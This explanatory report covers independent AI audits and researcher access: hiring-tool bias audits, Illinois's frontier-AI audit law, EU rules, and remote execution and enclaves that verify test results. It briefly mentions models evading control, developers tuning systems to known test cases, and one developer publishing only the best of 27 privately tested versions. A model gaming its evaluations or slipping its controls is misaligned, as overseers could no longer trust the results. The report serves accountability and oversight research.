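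An employer may also rely on an audit that pools several employers' records, provided that it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. For example, ten employers might pool records on 10,000 men and 10,000 women, with the screener advancing 40% of the men and 38% of the women overall. At one of the ten, a hospital, it might advance 400 of 1,000 men but only 280 of 1,000 women. The hospital's own impact ratio would be 0.70, but it could post the pooled ratio of 0.95.

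In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability, the choice of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself among the law's problems. They work for the audit firm Eticas and built software that helps employers comply with the law, so they have little commercial reason to criticize it.

### What does an employer's silence mean?

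Most employers seem to publish nothing. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked up 391 employers and recorded what a prospective applicant would find. They found audit reports from only 18 employers (4.6%) and the notice to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The study could not show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. According to an article from SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, the city narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting. A hospital whose recruiters treat the screener's score as one consideration among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to disclose that decision.

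So an employer that has posted nothing might not use such a tool, might believe, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover the one it uses, or might be ignoring the law. Applicants can't tell which of these is true, and the students couldn't either. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance".

The same discretion makes the published audits harder to interpret. Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean most hiring tools pass the four-fifths rule, or that employers with bad results decided the law didn't cover them. Suppose 200 employers use screening tools, and half the tools have ratios below 0.8. If only 20 employers publish audits, all with ratios above 0.8, the public will see only favorable results.

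Later searches found more audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and described extensive difficulties in doing so. That is few for a city the size of New York, but the count may be incomplete because an employer only has to put the summary on its own website.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties that start at $500. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The department had found one case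 of noncompliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

That gap is more damaging than the low number of published audits, because it concerns companies that a regulator had checked. DLA Piper expects the criticism to lead to stricter enforcement, but outsiders still couldn't infer anything from an employer's silence as long as employers can decide privately that the law doesn't cover them. It would help outsiders more, and cost very little, if every employer that uses a screening tool published a short statement naming the tool and explaining why the law does or doesn't cover it.

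### What will Illinois require of frontier developers?

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, contains a much more detailed audit mandate for a different kind of company and claim. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it requires annual independent audits, which the similar laws in California and New York do not.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The résumé screener's vendor would almost certainly be too small to be covered.

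The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's main section, which requires a published framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, along with a report on each new model. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The Act doesn't require tests for bias or ordinary error rates, so a developer could get a clean audit even if its frontier model wrongly rejected every qualified woman who applied for a job.

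The developer also writes the framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous. An audit can therefore find full compliance with a weak framework. The pymetrics audit had the same problem. Illinois at least requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including the security of the model's parameters and the risks of using models inside the company.

The Act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Because this ban is in the section that the audit covers, an auditor ought to compare the developer's public statements with its files. METR could make such a comparison at Anthropic only because the company had agreed to it.

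The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published, but it may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions could become a problem, since similar ones were among the terms that the New Jersey judges rejected in the TrueAllele case.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information they reviewed, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the Act. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. This is an improvement on a voluntary audit, where a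 reader may not know that a passage is missing.

State regulators don't necessarily see more than the public does, because the Act entitles the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency to the report "with redactions". If a developer removes too much, the officials who would have to object may not be able to see what was removed. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is little compared with the revenue of the largest developers.

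### What did the White House accord add?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

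The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms similarly.

It had no dates either until early December, when the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will each hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same day, they are to form their internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, so an auditor hired on time may have nothing to audit for the first month. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their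 work.

According to Mascellino, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Neither that account nor the list of deadlines includes a duty to publish the auditors' findings. The named risks don't include bias or ordinary error rates. An outsider can check in January whether each company has hired an auditor, but the findings may stay inside the company.

The companies also have to decide for themselves what "independent" means. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This definition is sensible, but the other five signatories don't have to adopt it.

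### Which audits does the EU require?

The EU's Digital Services Act has already led to published audits. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's rules, including those on illegal content, advertising and risks to fundamental rights. The auditor then gives a conclusion on each obligation and an overall opinion of positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so readers learn much more from the separate conclusions.

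The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, several of them from the big accounting firms. A platform must publish its report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but the European Commission and the national regulator get the full text, so they can judge whether the platform removed too much. Illinois officials may be unable to do this.

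These audits cover some information about AI error rates. Platforms must report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation systems, and the largest must break those indicators down by EU language. An auditor can therefore examine a platform's claim that its filter works as well in Maltese as in German. However, the law doesn't prescribe a formula for the indicators. One platform might count how often users successfully appeal a removal, while another has staff check a random sample. The first method misses mistakes that users didn't appeal, and neither figure can be reliably inferred from the other. An auditor may confirm that a platform published an indicator without confirming that it is a good one.

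The EU's AI Act covers the résumé screener more directly, but mostly lets vendors assess themselves. Before selling a high-risk system, a vendor must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Whether an outsider takes part depends on the type of system:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
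|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face identification | The vendor, if it fully applies the official technical standards; otherwise an outside assessor | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The vendor | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | The outside assessor that existing product law already requires, where it requires one | August 2, 2028 |

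The outside assessor is a "notified body", an organization that a national authority has approved for this work. It reviews the vendor's documentation and quality management, can examine the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the vendor's are unsatisfactory. The vendor chooses and pays the notified body. The public mainly learns that a certificate exists and who issued it.

The screener's vendor doesn't need a notified body. It will have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. Those instructions will go into a public database. From December 2027, an applicant in Europe may be able to read figures such as "5% for men and 5% for women", which would be more relevant than anything New York City requires. But the vendor will have measured and certified those figures itself, and nobody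 else has to check them unless a regulator decides to investigate.

This division seems hard to defend for hiring. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring tool can miss out on a job and seldom learns of the error, so complaints are less likely to expose a bad self-assessment. Legislators could reasonably worry, though, that there would be too few qualified assessors for every high-risk product.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

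In all of these arrangements, the company that needs a good result chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois and the Digital Services Act both forbid payment that depends on the audit's findings, and the Act also bars auditors from selling the platform certain related services in the year before or after the audit. But under both laws, auditors still have a reason to please the company, because they hope to be hired again. An auditor who charges $200,000 a year and expects to keep a client for five years risks losing $800,000 by reporting bad results in the first year.

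The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state's regulator to run an experiment on 473 factories. About half the factories got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

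The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to the payment. It also concerned a quantity that a second team could measure again. A false rejection rate is somewhat similar, because a second team could check it if the auditor keeps the test résumés. Whether a frontier developer's controls would stop a model from evading them is much less settled, and two honest auditors might well disagree about it.

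A central fund could also help the auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and can easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. A small assessor with two large clients may find it harder to offend one of them than an accounting firm with thousands of clients would.

An audit can be useful even when the client pays for it. Listed companies pay their financial auditors too, but in the United States those auditors work to detailed standards, and investors can sue them. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other services than for the audit. Congress then created a public board to inspect audit firms and restricted the consulting they can sell to audit clients. AI auditors so far have few such constraints. Krywko reports in *Can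 independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier company involves.

Some audit firms want to bring this system to AI. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the White House accord doesn't define who may conduct assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent review of auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation, in which an outside body certifies that an auditor is competent and impartial. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by an auditor at another firm, A-LIGN, adds that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless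 ones.

Both firms would probably gain from such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai discloses in the article, and an accreditation requirement would bring it customers and could keep out newer competitors. The argument about undercutting is still sound, because a vendor that only needs a document to post has every reason to buy the cheapest audit. But accreditation could reward experience with paperwork over knowledge of AI. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks, so a sensible scheme would have to admit specialist nonprofits as well as established firms.

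A government body could run the scheme instead of the profession. The European think tank interface has proposed that the EU's AI Office accredit and oversee evaluators of general-purpose models, partly so that developers feel safe showing them confidential material. Either way, qualified people are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would rule out most small auditors. He also thinks auditors need access to staff more than to documents, but fears that those who work alongside staff will befriend them.

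Better auditors would not make up for a law that has them measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives New York City's law as an example of a mandate too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Even if the city accredited all auditors, assigned them at random and paid them from a public fund, the screener's audit would still report an impact ratio of 0.95 and leave out the 32 qualified women the screener rejected.

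## Can researchers run their own tests inside a vendor's systems?

Auditors usually measure what a law or contract specifies. Researchers who could query a vendor's system might study other questions, such as how many qualified women a résumé screener rejects. Structured access lets them do this without the vendor handing over the model. The vendor keeps the system on its own computers, and outsiders use it through an interface that permits only certain kinds of study.

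*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) presents the idea mainly as a way to prevent misuse. A developer can let people use a trained model without giving them a copy of it. This requires rules about who may use the model and for what, and barriers that stop users from copying or modifying it to get around those rules. Both are easier to enforce when the model runs on the developer's servers than when it runs on a user's computer, because the developer can monitor use and withdraw access.

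Shevlane also suggested that an outside researcher could upload a program to analyse a model's internal workings. The developer would run it and send back the results. Because the developer decides who gets access, it could turn away the researchers most likely to embarrass it. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set a minimum level of access.

To find out what researchers need from a developer's interface, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They recommended that developers build "research APIs" (an API is an interface that lets one program use another). These would offer more than the commercial versions, including the probabilities behind each output, the option of fine-tuning a model (training it further), and more information about how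 the developer trained it. Developers would also keep old versions available so that other researchers could repeat a test after an update. Without enough information about training, researchers can misinterpret their results. One researcher attributed a model's behavior to a training method, but it emerged after publication that the developer hadn't used that method on that model.

### What does each grade of access add?

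The table pairs each grade of access with a question about the screener that a researcher could not properly answer using only the grades listed above it.

| Access | Question |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Does the screener wrongly reject a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men? |
| Output probabilities or scores | Would that gap close if the rejection score were 45 instead of 50? |
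| Fine-tuning | Does the gap grow when an employer retrains the screener on its own past hires? |
| Internal activations | Does the model still pick up an applicant's sex when the résumé has no name on it? |
| Full parameters | Which small edits to a résumé are most likely to turn an acceptance into a rejection? |
| Documents about development | Who decided which applicants counted as qualified, and did the vendor leave bad results unpublished? |

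Activations are the numbers a model computes between input and output. A researcher could run several thousand nameless résumés through a vendor's screener, collect the activations, and train a simple classifier to predict each applicant's sex from them. If the classifier does no better than chance, the screener probably isn't responding to sex, even indirectly. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about sex, perhaps because of career breaks, but the screener may not be using it.

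A researcher who has all of the model's parameters can calculate how a tiny change to any part of the input would affect the score, and use that to guide the search for failures. A researcher who sees only outputs can search by trial and error, but is likely to miss more failures. Even a complete copy of the model doesn't reveal how the vendor labelled its test data, so researchers would need development documents to check that.

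### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than inputs and outputs. An AI system accepts so many inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the test cases can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. When testers do find a problem, they can learn little about its cause from the outputs. Access to the system's internals (white-box access) helps with these problems, as do documents about its development. To limit leaks, a vendor could provide an interface that lets auditors run any analysis on the parameters but not copy them.

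The case against relying on black-box tests is strong for claims about what a system never does, or why it does something, but much weaker for claims about averages, such as most error rates. Casper and colleagues' own summary of techniques lists test sets among those that need only black-box access. Bucknall and Trager found that basic access to outputs was enough for many current evaluations, though it might not be for future models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and adds that its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the vendor connects the tester to the real product.

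Checking the claim "5% for men and 5% for women" therefore requires only black-box access and a fair sample of résumés whose correct outcomes are known. The same goes for an impact ratio, a false match rate in face recognition, or the AUC of a sepsis model. Sending identical résumés under different names can refute, but not prove, the claim "the screener never takes account of an applicant's name". No black-box test can show that the screener will remain fair after an employer retrains it.

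Sometimes a tester needs even less access. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into an algorithm the Dutch tax authority used to look for childcare benefit fraud. The investigators had only tables counting the algorithm's right and wrong decisions by gender, much like the screener's table, and could not query the algorithm or see the data it used. Their analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

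Poor data can harm an audit more than a low level of access. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicted whether people released from prison would reoffend, with a true racial disparity of 7 percentage points. More than 10% of the audits using samples of 1,000 people pointed to bias against the wrong group, as did about 25% of those using 500 people. Removing one important field from the records before running the model could also mislead the auditor. Vendors sometimes offer synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones, but the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* calls these "a misleading tool for audits" because they can miss the patterns an auditor is looking for. It is better to run the researcher's program where the real data is stored.

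### How does remote execution work?

Remote execution lets researchers analyse data that they never see. The nonprofit OpenMined makes free software for it, called PySyft, and Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how the French video platform Dailymotion used it. Applied to the résumé screener, the procedure would be:

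1. The vendor loads the screener's real decisions onto a server that it controls. It gives the researcher dummy data with the same columns but invented contents.
2. The researcher writes a program that counts wrongly rejected applicants by sex, and debugs it on the dummy data.
3. The researcher submits the program and explains its purpose. The vendor checks that it won't, for example, copy out whole résumés, and then approves or refuses it.
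4. The program runs on the real data inside the vendor's server.
5. Only the agreed result leaves, in this case "20 of 400 men, 32 of 400 women", perhaps with some noise added.

Researchers never hold the data, so they and the vendor can skip much of the usual legal negotiation. But researchers have to trust that the vendor loaded every decision, that the decisions came from the product in use, and that the program ran unaltered. Beers and Toner say future versions could include checks against a vendor deleting logs or swapping the model.

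The vendor can also refuse any request, as the owner could in every deployment that Beers and Toner knew of. They therefore suggest that legislation should require companies to allow important research they would rather decline. As an easier first step, vendors could publish a list of the questions they refused.

### What did OpenMined's projects find?

The Dailymotion project was part of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, technology companies and civil society groups. New Zealand and France founded it after a terrorist killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in 2019 and streamed the attack online. Its members promised to review whether their algorithms push users towards extremist content. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, reports that four outside researchers sent queries to Dailymotion and LinkedIn in the project's first phase, which ended in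 November 2023.

At Dailymotion, the researchers compared videos' scores for sexual or suggestive content with how heavily the algorithms recommended them, and found that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. LinkedIn's data had about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in a user's feed in one session, according to OpenDP, which makes the privacy software that the researchers used there. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* says that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations.

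These findings are modest, and the projects are better evidence that the method works than that the algorithms are harmless. A concentrated distribution isn't necessarily unfair, since a few videos may just be very popular, and none of the results that OpenMined highlights is about terrorist content. The researchers worked from logs of past recommendations, so they couldn't try their own inputs. Both platforms had also agreed to take part, and OpenMined announced that Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, had pledged $500,000 to support the research.

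A later trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute did let the evaluator choose the inputs. The trial ran the institute's biology questions on a model Anthropic supplied, inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer, so neither side saw the other's secret. Anthropic could read the code that fed in the questions, but not the questions themselves. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. However, the trial used stand-ins for real secrets. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had already made public, and the questions were also public. Beers and Toner expect the largest models to require significant engineering work.

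### How much accuracy does privacy cost?

Even an interface that returns only totals can reveal private information about individuals. Suppose a researcher asks how many qualified women the screener rejected in March, and the answer is 32. The researcher then repeats the question but excludes a particular applicant, and the answer is 31. That applicant was therefore a qualified woman whom the screener rejected.

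The answers to queries can also reveal enough to copy the product. If the screener's score were a weighted sum of 20 features plus a constant, a researcher could work out the whole formula from 21 exact scores for well-chosen résumés. Modern models are far more complicated, but imitation is still a risk, so Shevlane suggests limiting the number of queries.

A limit on queries does little for the applicant, whom two questions were enough to expose. Differential privacy, which Meta used for its racial counts, protects her by adding random noise to each answer. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any particular answer by at most a factor of *e*^ε, which is 1.65 when ε is 0.5. A smaller ε gives more protection and requires more noise. With the usual method for counts, the noise is below about 3/ε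 in 95% of cases. If the true false rejection rate for women in the test is 8%, the researcher would usually receive a figure in these ranges:

| ε | Noise in the count | 32 of 400 rejected | 320 of 4,000 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±6 | 6.5% to 9.5% | 7.85% to 8.15% |
| 0.1 | ±30 | 0.5% to 15.5% | 7.25% to 8.75% |
| 0.05 | ±60 | 0% to 23% | 6.5% to 9.5% |

The noise in the count doesn't grow with the number of people, so it matters less in a large test. With 400 qualified people of each sex, the gap between men and women has a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points from chance alone, and noise at an ε of 0.5 widens it only to about 3.9. Simulations by Zaccour and colleagues gave similar results, with noisy counts remaining reliable at an ε of about 0.5 with 1,000 people and at 0.05 with more than 5,000. So privacy is rarely a good reason to withhold an overall error rate. It can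 be a good reason to withhold the rate for a very small group, because with only 20 qualified applicants, an error of 6 people in the count shifts the rate by 30 percentage points.

A researcher could ask the same question 100 times, average the answers and usually recover the true count despite the noise. The system therefore sets a privacy budget, which limits the total ε across all answers. With a budget of 0.5, a researcher can ask one question at ε = 0.5 or ten at ε = 0.05 each, but the noise would make the ten answers nearly useless for a group of 400 women.

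LinkedIn's data managers set the budgets for the research there. A vendor that sets the budget could make an unwelcome question unanswerable while appearing to cooperate. Zaccour and colleagues warn more generally that organizations can release poor data and claim to be transparent while keeping disparities hidden. Publishing the budget with the results would make this easier to spot.

### Who has to let researchers in?

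Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, which include discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The regulator then sends the company a formal request. If the company objects that the request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, it has to propose another way of providing the data, and the regulator decides.

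This removes the veto that companies had in OpenMined's projects, but only for the very large services that the Act also requires to pay for audits. LinkedIn is one of them (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), but a company that sells résumé screeners to employers almost certainly isn't. ChatGPT was added on August 31, 2026, and has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It counts as a search engine because the Act has no category for large AI services, according to notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). The data-access duty will cover ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), but search is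 only part of what people use the chatbot for.

Researchers may also get less than they need. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the Act never defines "data" and argues that companies exploit this by offering only anonymized totals and ready-made datasets. With only these, researchers could perhaps learn how often LinkedIn showed a job to men and to women, but couldn't submit invented profiles to find out why. Burnat and Davidson (2025), in *The Accountability Paradox*, found that X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta had restricted their interfaces in ways that prevent independent checks of parts of content moderation and amplification. In December 2025, in its first decision against a company for breaking the Act, the Commission faulted X partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

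Government institutes can get deeper access to the most advanced models, but mostly to study risks other than bias. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. When its British counterpart became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias. It prioritizes dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so its access to frontier models is unlikely to help job applicants find out whether a hiring tool treats them fairly.

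## What does a secure enclave prove about a test result?

With remote execution, researchers have to trust that the vendor's server ran their program unaltered on the real model. A secure enclave can replace much of that trust with evidence. It is designed so that its operator cannot read or alter what is inside, and the processor can sign a statement of which code is running there. An outsider can use that statement to confirm that a particular program tested a particular model on a particular set of cases, and that nobody changed the result afterwards.

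### How does an enclave work?

The operator of an ordinary server can read everything in its memory. The operator can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back invented results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how enclaves deal with both problems.

The chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor at the factory, and the processor derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, so an operator who inspects that memory finds only encrypted data. The temporary key disappears when the enclave stops.

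Outsiders find out what is running inside through remote attestation:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the enclave's public key and a random number that the outsider has just supplied, which shows that the report is new.
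3. The outsider checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurements with those of the published code.
4. If everything matches, the outsider encrypts their data so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it in.

The comparison in step 3 works only if anyone can compile the published source code into a bit-for-bit identical file, which will have the same hash. Without such "reproducible builds", the report shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one. Most users don't need to compile the code themselves, since a single person who gets a different hash and publishes it can expose a substitution.

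Somebody also has to read the code, because the processor will sign a program's measurement even if the program sends a copy of every résumé to the vendor. The operating system needs changes too, such as disabling remote login. Otherwise, an administrator could log in and alter the program after the processor has signed the report.

### How would an enclave audit of the screener work?

Suppose an auditor has the 2,000 test résumés and a list of who is qualified, and wants to keep both secret so that the vendor can't tune the screener to them. The vendor wants to keep its model secret. They agree on a short test program that counts the qualified men and women whom the model rejects, and they publish its source code. Then they rent an enclave from a cloud company, and each checks the attestation report.

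The vendor encrypts its model, the rejection score and the code that turns résumés into numbers, and sends them to the enclave. The auditor does the same with the résumés and the list. The enclave runs the program and releases a signed statement that the model with this hash wrongly rejected 20 of 400 men and 32 of 400 women in the test set with that hash. The enclave then shuts down. The auditor has not seen the model, and the vendor has not seen the résumés.

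The vendor's secret code has to process the résumés and might leak them. Trask and colleagues propose letting the vendor redact parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an approved list. The list would include operations such as adding two tables of numbers, but nothing that can send data out of the enclave. Software can check that the redacted parts follow this rule without showing them to the auditor.

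The signed statement settles one of the four checks and helps with two others:

| Check | Does the signed result settle it? |
|---|---|
| The test data suit the claim | No. The hash identifies the test set but doesn't show that the résumés resemble those of real applicants. |
| The vendor computed the measure correctly | Yes, provided that somebody competent has read the test program. |
| The vendor reported the results in full | Partly. The program gives a rate for each sex, but the vendor may have run other tests and kept quiet about them. |
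| The tested system is the one in use | Partly. The hash identifies the tested model, but the vendor can still sell a different one. |

An enclave is most useful for the second check. If the program divided the 32 wrongly rejected women by all 620 rejected women, anyone could find the mistake in the published code.

A secure enclave does much less to stop a vendor from publishing only its best result. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that privately tested 27 versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots, and published the top scorer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the developer as Meta. An enclave could have signed all 27 scores, and readers would still have seen only the best. A public log that recorded each test as it started would have revealed the other 26 tests.

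### What did "Attestable Audits" build?

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of such an audit at the University of Cambridge. Their protocol has three stages, each inside an enclave:

1. In an optional first stage, the enclave compresses the developer's model so that it needs less memory, and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to that of the compressed version.
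2. The developer loads the model and the auditor loads the test code and data, all encrypted. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result in a public log, signed together with the hashes of the model and the test.
3. When members of the public use the model, it runs in an enclave that refuses to start if the model's hash doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with a signature tying it to the audited model and its score.

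The researchers tried it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model that Meta had already made public. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (document summaries) and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke toxic answers). The model ran in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run language models. The table compares the compressed model inside an enclave with the same model outside one and with the uncompressed model on a GPU. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

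| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the price, mainly because the researchers had to rent a larger machine to get the same four cores. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU. At the paper's prices, running the model in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The paper's headline gives the cost of the audit as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio is for an ordinary processor with no enclave.

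For a test of the résumé screener, the delay would matter more than the money. If each of the 2,000 résumés were 1,000 tokens long and the model read them at the speeds in the table, the test would cost about $116 and take twelve and a half days on one such machine. On the GPU, it would cost $2.40 and take less than three hours. Models usually read faster than they write, so the test would probably take less time than this, and an auditor could also split the work among several machines.

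Compression is a bigger problem for interpreting the result. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in the enclave, against 58.9% for the full model on the GPU. Some of that gap came from answers in a format the test program couldn't read, and without them the compressed model scored 57.4%. The two models also ran with different settings. Still, the signature from the first stage shows that one model was made from the other, not that they behave alike. Even a small change in applicants' scores could push more qualified women than men below a screener's cutoff, so the auditor would have to test the version that employers use.

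Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Everyone has to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave hardware. Enclaves had too little memory for large models, and those with GPUs could not yet combine several GPUs. Users could still extract information about the model by asking it enough questions. The researchers didn't build a version with GPUs, but they expected it to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

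### Has anyone tested a real secret model this way?

The 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used a GPU enclave, but with public stand-ins for the secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, gives a first-hand account. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the test set had only five rows. With everyone on one call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes. The enclave took 71 seconds of that to receive the files, run the test and return the results.

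The trial's main purpose was to show that staff at two organizations could agree on a computation and approve it, and they did. It didn't show that either organization would trust the system with a real secret. The outside researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

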